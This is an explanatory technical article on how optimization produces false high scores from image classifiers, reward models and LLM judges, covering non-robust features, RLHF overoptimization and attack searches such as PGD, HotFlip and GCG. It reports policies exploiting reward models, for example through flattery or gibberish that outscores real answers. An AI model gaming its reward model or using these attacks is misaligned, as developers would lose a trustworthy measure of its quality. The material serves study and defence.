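# Optimizing inputs against learned classifiers and reward models that rely on non-robust features

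## What it means to optimize an input against a learned evaluator

A learned evaluator is a machine learning model that scores an input. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns the probability that it shows a dog. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade text. People usually apply evaluators to inputs produced independently of the score, such as photographs from a camera. Optimizing an input against an evaluator means changing the input, or the system that produces it, to raise the score. Developers train chat assistants and steer image generators this way.

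The target score is the number that the optimization raises. It stands in for the intended concept, which is the property people care about, such as "a dog" or "a good answer". A reference score is a separate measure of the same concept, and nobody optimizes it. If a company trains an assistant against a reward model and then pays people to rate the answers, the reward model's output is the target score and the ratings are the reference score. Goodhart's law holds that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects this law with the gap that can open between the target score and the reference score.

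A false high score is a high target score on an input that does not satisfy the intended concept. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme example in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. The prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, and their attack produced repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. The reward model under attack, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had ranked first on a public benchmark for reward models. It gave this text 43.75 points, compared with 30.63 for an answer by OpenAI's GPT-5.

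### Where the number comes from

A classifier learns from labeled examples. The image classifier AlexNet learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. For each photograph, the network computes 1,000 raw values, one per label, and a final softmax step turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. Training lowers the loss −log p(y | x), where x is the image and y is its label. The loss is about 0.1 when the network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it assigns 0.01.

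That loss does not depend on which patterns the classifier uses to predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or a pair of ears is no more special to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Softmax probabilities must also sum to 1, so they only compare the labels with one another. A probability of 99% for "lion" means that lion beats the other 999 labels, but the image may still look unlike any real photograph.

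Answers to open-ended questions have no correct label, so a reward model usually learns from comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed labelers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four contains six pairs, a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. For each pair, training lowers

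loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice. The difference between two scores is the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other, so equal scores predict an even split and a lead of one point predicts a preference 73% of the time.

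The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A reward of 43.75 therefore means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Read as log odds, the gibberish story's 13-point lead over GPT-5 gives odds of roughly half a million to one in its favour.

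The same kind of model does about as well as one could ask on ordinary responses. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In cross-validation, reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. These figures come from responses that language models wrote before any optimization against these reward models, so they don't show how accurate the reward models are on very different kinds of text.

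### Three ways to raise a score

The direct method for an image classifier is gradient ascent on the pixels, which adjusts the image while holding the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. At each step, an algorithm computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen label, then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and stopped when the network's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable.

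Text cannot be changed in small steps of this kind because words are discrete. The usual methods instead use the language model that writes the text, called the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

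The best-known use of reinforcement learning for this purpose is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that human judgement is expensive, so a model supplies the reward and people supply only enough comparisons to train that model. Ouyang and colleagues describe three steps. Labelers write example answers, and the developers fine-tune a language model to imitate them. Labelers then rank outputs, and the developers train a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The data sets for these steps held about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, and the last contained no human labels.

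That final step makes the policy an optimizer against the reward model. Within a run, the reward model's score determines which answers become more probable, and no person's opinion of an answer affects the update. If flattery outscores accuracy and the policy sometimes flatters, the update reinforces flattery. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that exploiting the reward model is therefore part of the policy's training objective. The "adversary" in such a case may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for fitting a network's weights, so it needs no intention or great intelligence.

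Developers usually put a brake on this process. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the policy π maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀. It measures, in units called nats, how far the optimized distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. Suppose that a model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and that training makes it answer "yes" always. The divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69 nats. For best-of-n sampling Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives a reason for the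 penalty that bears directly on false high scores: it keeps the policy's text close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

Image generators offer a further route. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the noise at each of many steps. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added a classifier to this process, one that they had trained on noisy images so that it could score the half-finished ones. At every step the diffusion model proposes a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. Classifier guidance moves the mean to

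μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | x_t),

where x_t is the current noisy image, y is the class that the user wants, and the gradient is the same kind of quantity that drives gradient ascent on pixels. The scale s sets how hard the classifier pushes. At s = 0 it has no influence, and larger values give more typical images of the class at the price of variety.

The diffusion model's denoising limits how far the classifier can push the image, since it keeps drawing the image back towards the pictures it learned from. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) nevertheless observes that the procedure can be interpreted as a gradient-based attack on the classifier. This is compatible with Dhariwal and Nichol's report, which describes the resulting images rather than the method. The later paper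 also questions common measures of image quality, which themselves rely on a classifier, so a good result on them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Two early findings

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too slight for people to notice can make a network label a photograph differently. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a picture of a lion is labeled a "library" after such a change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these inputs as dataset examples with a small perturbation, deliberately chosen to be the worst possible, that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. More broadly, an adversarial example is any input constructed to make a model give a wrong output.

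We can call an output wrong only if we know the correct one. This is easy for the lion, because the picture still shows a lion. Researchers define a perturbation set, which contains the changes to an input that they allow and assume leave its true label unchanged. A typical set for images lets each pixel change by at most a few of its 256 brightness levels. A set for text might contain changes to spacing or punctuation that don't affect an answer's quality. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a single colon was enough to make LLM judges give high scores regardless of the answer's quality.

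The choice of set is a simplification, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) warns against relying on it too heavily. Someone trying to get malware past a detector doesn't need to make it resemble a harmless program, and someone trying to defeat a copyright filter can rotate the image.

Nguyen and colleagues hoped to evolve recognizable pictures, but produced images far from real photographs. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class, randomly alters one of these images, and replaces the stored image for any class in which the altered version scores higher. Against a network that reads handwritten digits, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to turn random pixels into images that the network classed as digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though none of them looked like digits.

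ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of pixel noise, AlexNet's median confidence was only 21.59%, though images for 45 of the 1,000 classes did reach 99%. A second encoding, which favours symmetric and repeating patterns, raised the median to 88.11% in a quarter of the generations. Images resembling television static therefore scored highly for only a minority of classes, and most of the high scores on ImageNet went to patterned images. Some of these contained recognizable parts of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", and a person who knew the class could often guess what had raised the score.

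Szegedy's altered lion lies inside a small perturbation set around a real photograph. An evolved pattern has no original to stay close to, and only a person looking at it can tell that it is not a baseball. This difference matters for any attempt at defence, because a guarantee for every image within a few brightness levels of a real photograph does not cover the evolved pattern.

### Four questions to keep apart

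Arguments about optimized inputs tend to run several claims together, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

False high scores exist for the evaluators above, and Zhang and colleagues found hundreds of them. In their most effective attack, they passed a language model's output through a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary and trained the language model to raise the score of the scrambled text. All 800 final responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, with a mean of 43.78 against 17.48. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42, so the reward model does not give gibberish high scores in general, but optimization found particular gibberish that does score highly.

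Zhang and colleagues scrambled the vocabulary, which normal training runs don't do, and switched off the KL penalty, so their results may not apply to ordinary optimization. Gao and colleagues studied a setup closer to practice. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized against the smaller ones with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime where the true score falls as the target score rises. The fall in gold score shows that ordinary methods can do damage, but not which properties of the text are responsible.

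Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because classifiers depend on non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data, but a change within the perturbation set can reverse their relationship to it. They add that their findings do not exclude other causes, and they cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without using any such feature. Reward models also have known weaknesses that are easier to see, such as a preference for long answers.

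Adversarial training fits a model to the worst inputs that a search can find within the perturbation set. Classifiers trained this way seem to guide image generators better. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), human raters clearly preferred images guided by such a classifier to those from Dhariwal and Nichol's method, but this preference doesn't show whether robust training removes false high scores. Nguyen and colleagues tried a cruder remedy, adding their fooling images to the training data as a separate class and then running the search again. On ImageNet, the median confidence for fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On handwritten digits, they repeated the process 15 times, and the evolutionary search still found new fooling images with a median confidence of 99.15%.

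## How non-robust features let a score rise without the concept

A small change to a photograph may raise a classifier's score for the wrong class because of a flaw in that classifier, such as a quirk it picked up from too little training data. Or the change may have added a pattern that people can't see but that accompanies the class in ordinary photographs. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes these as two possible worlds. In the first, a better classifier would stop making the mistake without giving up useful information, while in the second it could stop only by ignoring information that helps it with ordinary images. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe belong to the second world.

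### Useful features and robust features

Their definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or respond to a faint regularity in the pixels that has no name. To make features comparable, Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each one so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

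E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Let Δ be the perturbation set. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

For each input, the minimum is reached at the permitted change δ that most harms the feature. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so under the worst permitted changes it points to the wrong class on average.

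A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight w_f, adds up the results and a constant b, and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest training loss is

loss = −E[ y · ( b + Σ w_f f(x) ) ].

Each feature lowers this loss by its weight times its usefulness. The perturbation set appears nowhere in the formula, so a feature gains nothing by being robust. Adversarial training minimizes

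E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

instead. A large weight on a non-robust feature is now a liability, because a permitted change can make that feature count towards the wrong class.

### A linear example

Suppose that an input has 10,001 coordinates. The first equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other 10,000 is 0.02 times the label plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. Any one of these on its own predicts the label 50.8% of the time, barely better than a coin. The evaluator's score is

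s(x) = x₁ + (x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₁) / 100.

The sum term averages 2 times the label, since 10,000 × 0.02 / 100 = 2, and its noise has standard deviation 1. The sign of the sum term matches the label about 97.7% of the time, so 10,000 coordinates that are each nearly uninformative predict the label better together than the one good coordinate does. The full score is right 99.1% of the time. After scaling to unit variance, the first coordinate has a usefulness of 0.90 and the sum term 0.89.

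Suppose an optimizer can change each coordinate by at most 0.04. A typical input of class −1 has a first coordinate of −1, a sum term of −2 and a score of −3. Raising every coordinate by 0.04 raises the first term by 0.04 and the sum term by 10,000 × 0.04 / 100 = 4. The score becomes +1.04, which means class +1, but the first coordinate is still −0.96. If people judge the class by that coordinate, they would still choose −1. Over the whole data set, the worst change of this size cuts the score's accuracy from 99.1% to about 14%, while a classifier that used only the first coordinate would stay at 95%.

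Random noise of the same size would not reveal the problem. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.04 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum term typically moves by about 0.04, a hundredth of the change the optimizer produces.

The result depends on how the rules limit the change. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula for any linear feature with weights a under a limit of size ε:

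robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ.

Here ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the feature before scaling, and the dual norm ‖a‖* is the most the feature can rise per unit of permitted change. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for the first coordinate and 100 for the sum term. At ε = 0.04, the first coordinate then has a robust usefulness of 0.86 and the sum term −0.89. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the dual norm is the length of the weight vector, which is 1 for both. At a length of 0.5, the sum term is then more robust, with a robust usefulness of 0.67 against 0.40 for the first coordinate. Whether a feature counts as non-robust therefore depends on the perturbation set.

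### Training on images without non-robust features

Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to edit whole data sets, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They limited attacks to a Euclidean length of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, an attack of that length changes each value by about two brightness levels out of 255.

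Their first data set was meant to contain only the features that a robust classifier uses. For each training image x, they recorded the activations of an adversarially trained network in the layer just before the output. They then took an unrelated training image, adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave the result the label of x. Since the starting image had no connection with that label, any feature the robust network ignored should carry no information about the label. They trained a new classifier on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network.

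| Training images and method | Accuracy without attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data thus gave an ordinarily trained classifier a fair amount of robustness, which counts against explaining non-robustness by the training method or the architecture alone. The classifier was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Part of the gap comes from the difference between edited and real photographs. Against perturbations of length 0.25, the classifier's accuracy was 62.49% on unseen robustified test images and 48.27% on real ones.

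### Training on images that look mislabeled

To find out whether non-robust features suffice for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which those features should be the only helpful signal. They trained an ordinary classifier and chose a target class for each training image. They then used a hundred steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to move the image towards the target class, and relabelled it as that class. PGD takes gradient steps on the input and returns it to the perturbation set after each one. They trained a new classifier on these altered images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

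In the random version, each image gets a random target class, so the visible object has almost no connection with the new label. In the shifted version, each image's target is the next class in the list, so every dog is labeled "frog". The visible object then predicts the new label perfectly, but a classifier that relied on it would label dogs as frogs in the test and score close to zero.

The new classifiers reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 43.7% with shifted ones. Guessing gives 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. On restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine larger ones, they reached 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6% for training on the original images. The ImageNet results are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 classes in the groups are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" could score about 58%, but neither relabeled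 set would train a classifier to favour that answer.

The linear example shows why this can work. With shifted labels, the first coordinate tends to point to the opposite of the new label, while the attack has moved the sum term to match the new label. A new classifier might learn the score −x₁ plus the sum term, which classifies about 85% of the original data correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the shifted classifier on the original CIFAR-10 test images. It gave 43.7% of them their true class and 16.2% the next class in the list, so it relied more on the invisible pattern than on the visible object. The result reversed when they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, with the new classifier giving 5.8% of the images their true class and 65.5% the next one. Attacking the robust network had evidently added little pattern for the classifier to learn.

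Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tried random targets on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, reached 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a two-class pneumonia set.

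The same idea may also explain why adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they fool models other than the one they were made for. Two networks that learn from similar data should pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses one of these features should affect both networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted images, whose perturbations were made using a ResNet-50. The architectures that then did best on ordinary photographs were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. Five architectures are a small sample, but a result in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) points the same way. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and new classifiers could not learn the classes from them.

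### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a case simple enough for proofs. Inputs from classes +1 and −1 follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each change relative to the spread of the data in that direction, as Mahalanobis distance does. The perturbations are limited by Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike.

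In a two-coordinate example, classes +1 and −1 have means (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The second coordinate's mean is two standard deviations from the boundary, so it predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first. The classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 20. An optimizer can therefore gain most of the score difference between the classes by changing the second coordinate by only 0.4, while the classes are 2 apart on the first.

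The theorem covers an adversary who pays a penalty, at a rate C, for the size of the change. The extra loss that this adversary can cause is

tr[ ( I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d,

where d is the number of coordinates and tr adds the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the two-coordinate case with C = 200, the narrow coordinate contributes 3 and the wide one 0.01. For a fixed total variance, the loss is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, because the two measures of distance then agree except for scale. In this model a non-robust feature is simply a direction in which they disagree: a short Euclidean step is a long one relative to the data.

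Robust training still learns the true mean but replaces the covariance with

Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + ( Σ/λ + Σ²/4 )^(1/2),

where λ falls as the permitted change grows. The proof covers small changes and a slightly relaxed version of the problem. Since the formula adds variance in every direction, a narrow direction ends up looking much wider than it is, and its weight shrinks. At λ = 4 the weights in the example become 0.69 and 0.66.

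These weights are also the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so gradient ascent follows them. For the ordinary classifier, the gradient makes an angle of 76 degrees with the line between the two class means. Moving an input along the gradient raises its score quickly but hardly moves it towards the other class in the coordinate where the classes differ most. At λ = 4 the angle is 32 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training reduces the largest angle over all possible class means. If the result carries over to deep networks, it would help explain why robust classifiers seem to guide image generators better.

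The gain in robustness usually lowers accuracy, because the best classifier for this data uses both coordinates in full. This trade-off is not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe another pair of distributions for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although training with any standard loss would produce an accurate classifier that is not robust.

### Leaks in the relabeling experiment

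In the random version of the relabeling experiment, a new classifier can still learn from robust features, because the attack changes them along with the non-robust ones. In the linear example, the attack moves the first coordinate by 0.04 towards the new label. With random labels, that coordinate would otherwise carry no information about the label, so even this small shift creates a correlation that the classifier can learn.

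Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with ten provably robust linear features. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random version, and 6.81% after training on the shifted one. The total to compare with the 23.5% is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses, which is the figure for restricted ImageNet. Since guessing gives 10%, the leak accounts for about a quarter of the gain over chance. This is a lower bound, because more complex robust features could leak more.

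The shifted version avoids this problem because its robust features point strongly to the wrong class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse this. The 6.81%, which is below chance, is consistent with that explanation. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the shifted version partly for this reason. The case for non-robust features therefore rests on the 43.7%, and on the 33.4% in the replication by Crawford and colleagues. The medical results are weaker evidence because Mouton and colleagues used only random targets.

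The shifted version also addresses an objection to the definition. Goh pointed out that combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing produces a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. If attacks exploited only such mixtures, they would change the uninformative part and leave the informative part paired with the wrong label. A classifier trained on the shifted images would then fail on ordinary ones. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition allows these mixtures and that a more precise one has yet to be found.

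In the same discussion, Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier might just be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it cannot be copying the weights, because the experiment also works between different architectures. It can copy features, but a copied feature helps on the test images only if it predicts the class there, which is what they had originally claimed.

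### Other training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help a supervised classifier, which learns from labels. They ask whether a pattern should be called useful if it helps only one training method. A meaningless planted mark can also lead a classifier to the desired label.

Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching activations, the same procedure that produced the robustified set and its control. On each version they trained one network with labels and three without. The three methods without labels were contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognize two altered copies of the same image; masked image modeling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. They then used a linear classifier to predict the class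 from each network's internal representation, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

The three label-free methods had non-robust features of their own. When another network learned from patterns made by attacking a contrastive network, it reached 60.0% accuracy with contrastive training but only 18.7% with supervised training. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between training methods. Some of this depends on the attack. An attack that used the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, while one that only pushed an image's representation away from the original lowered it to 33.2%.

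This is a good reason not to treat non-robust features as hidden knowledge about what dogs look like. It matters less for an optimizer, which only needs a pattern that raises the score from the evaluator it is run against. It also doesn't account for the 43.7%, because Li and colleagues did not use the relabeled sets.

Li and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on the robustified images with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Accuracy was 18.9% under perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured. It was 12.4% with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, and the worst of the four training methods tested under that limit reached only 0.23%. They conclude that robust features alone may not make a model robust, and that some of the weakness lies in the model rather than the data.

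Crawford and colleagues found an even larger gap but explain it differently. Under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255, their adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while an ordinary network trained on robustified images kept 2.0%. Most of the successful attacks on the second network also affected separately trained copies of it, which they take as a sign that the attacks changed patterns in the data. They then used this network to make another set of edited images, which looked like the non-robust control images. They argue that ordinary training had found non-robust features in the supposedly robust data, because a data set does not determine how a network will process it. This explanation removes one argument for a separate weakness, but it also means that robustifying the images had not removed all their non-robust features.

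### Explanations inside the network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because they contain few features at a time. An attack can activate many features at once, each of which adds a little to the target, much as 10,000 small changes move the sum term in the linear example.

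They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and, with one exception, also increased vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, an image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to measure superposition indirectly. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) hypothesizes that features an attack can flip raise the adversarial loss directly and also interfere more with other features, so dropping them helps the network in two ways.

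Superposition could be how a network uses non-robust features, or it could be a rival explanation. If an attack works through interference, the pattern it adds may consist of fragments of unrelated features and need not predict the target class in real photographs. Gorton and Lewis argue that training on the relabeled images would still succeed, because the fragments come from circuits that are useful for other inputs. The argument is so far theoretical, and it has to explain why the new classifiers learned the correct class and not just something about images in general.

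### What an optimizer can expect

High accuracy on held-out data does not ensure that a score will still track the concept when inputs are optimized against it. The score in the linear example is right 99.1% of the time. Its weakness comes from using a pattern that does predict the label, so it is not a case of overfitting that more data could fix. Pairwise training of a reward model is similar. The Bradley–Terry loss also has no perturbation set, and using any pattern that predicts the labelers' choices will lower the loss.

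A second evaluator trained on similar data by the same method is a poor check on the first, because it probably relies on some of the same patterns, so false high scores can transfer to it. The results from Li and colleagues suggest that an evaluator trained by a different method would catch more false high scores, at least until someone optimizes against both.

An evaluator that ignores non-robust features will often be less accurate on clean data, before optimization begins. On the tissue images, Mouton and colleagues measured 88.55% accuracy for ordinary training and 76.08% for adversarial training. When they blurred the images, added noise or otherwise degraded them, accuracy was 24.89% for ordinary training and 45.78% for adversarial training. A developer who picks evaluators by their accuracy on clean data would therefore choose the one that does worse on degraded images. Non-robust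 features may even do harm when nobody has altered the input. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of unmodified test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones. But any two imperfect models will fail on different images, so the existence of such a set is weak evidence about the cause.

A feature that counts as robust can also produce a false high score, so none of this shows that a given false high score comes from a non-robust feature. In the linear example, an optimizer that goes outside the perturbation set could get a very large score from the robust first coordinate by setting it to 50, a value that never occurs in the data.

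The optimization method also affects which features raise the score. Suppose best-of-n sampling chooses from 1,000 unaltered inputs, all of class −1. About nine will score above zero by chance, and in roughly eight of those the first coordinate is wrong. Selection therefore mostly finds errors in this robust coordinate, whereas gradient steps against the same evaluator mostly exploit the non-robust sum term.

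## Searching an evaluator for false high scores

Before optimizing against an evaluator, a developer can search it for false high scores. One kind of search is rarely enough, because different methods tend to find different errors, as they did in the linear example. Search methods also differ in how much access to the evaluator they need and in which inputs they can reach.

A high score counts as false only if something other than the evaluator shows that the input is bad. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this check part of the search. Its evaluator is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. An attacker model uses a record of earlier attempts to write a response and name a defect in it. The attack succeeds only if the response gets full marks and a separate judge model confirms that the defect is present and seriously lowers the response's quality. The judge is also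 a learned evaluator, so the same text could fool both.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) take a prompt for which a benchmark supplies a better and a worse response, edit the worse one, and count a success when it outscores the better one. This rule is easy to apply and needs no judge, but it assumes that the edits do not improve the response.

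### Gradient steps on pixels and embeddings

Projected gradient descent is the standard search for images. If the rules limit the change to each pixel separately, one step is

x ← Π( x + α · sign( ∇s(x) ) ),

where s is the target score and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, and Π moves any pixel that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest permitted value. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that PGD also begins at a random point inside the set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses such a search in adversarial training.

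In the linear example, the gradient is the same everywhere. With α = 0.01 and a limit of 0.04, eight steps are enough to push every coordinate to its upper limit from any starting point. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so different starting points can lead to different final scores. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

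Projected gradient descent needs the evaluator's gradient, which in practice requires access to its weights. It can reach any image in the perturbation set but none outside it, so it would not find the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved.

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which PGD can adjust as it would the pixels of an image. The adjusted embedding usually matches no real token, so neither a person nor a policy could produce it as text. Tamber and colleagues adjust embeddings only for training, and attack their models with real text.

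### Swapping tokens with the help of the gradient

*HotFlip* (2017) uses the gradient to choose which token to replace. It represents each position in the text by a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, where the entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing token a with token b at position i lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the score is therefore

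∂s/∂x(i, b) − ∂s/∂x(i, a).

A 200-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow about 20 million single-token swaps, far too many to score individually. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that one forward pass and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate which swap is best. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly from one token to the other and can be badly wrong, so a careful search also scores the most promising candidates exactly. Beam search keeps the best K texts after each round and edits all of them in the next, which takes on the order of K × r passes for r rounds.

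In 2023, Zou and colleagues used a related method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), to find prompts that elicit harmful answers from chatbots. Tamber and colleagues group it with HotFlip because it also uses gradients to propose token swaps. Both methods need the model's weights and can produce almost any string of tokens, most of which make no sense. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, 40 HotFlip swaps turned the second half of a passage about trees into nonsense and made a search model rank the passage first for a question about caffeine.

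### Edits that need only the score

Tamber and colleagues also ran two searches that don't need access to the weights. One makes random edits, such as inserting characters or duplicating words. The other hides a word and tries replacements predicted by a second language model, which keeps the text more readable. All three searches, including HotFlip, ran for up to 512 steps. At each step, they made 16 variants of each of 16 versions of the text, scored all 256 and kept the best 16.

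The experiment used 100 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with one better response and three worse ones. It excluded every prompt on which any of the compared models already preferred a worse response. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of edits, with each failed attack counted as 512 edits.

| Reward model | Random edits | HotFlip swaps | Suggested words |
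|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained by Tamber and colleagues | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
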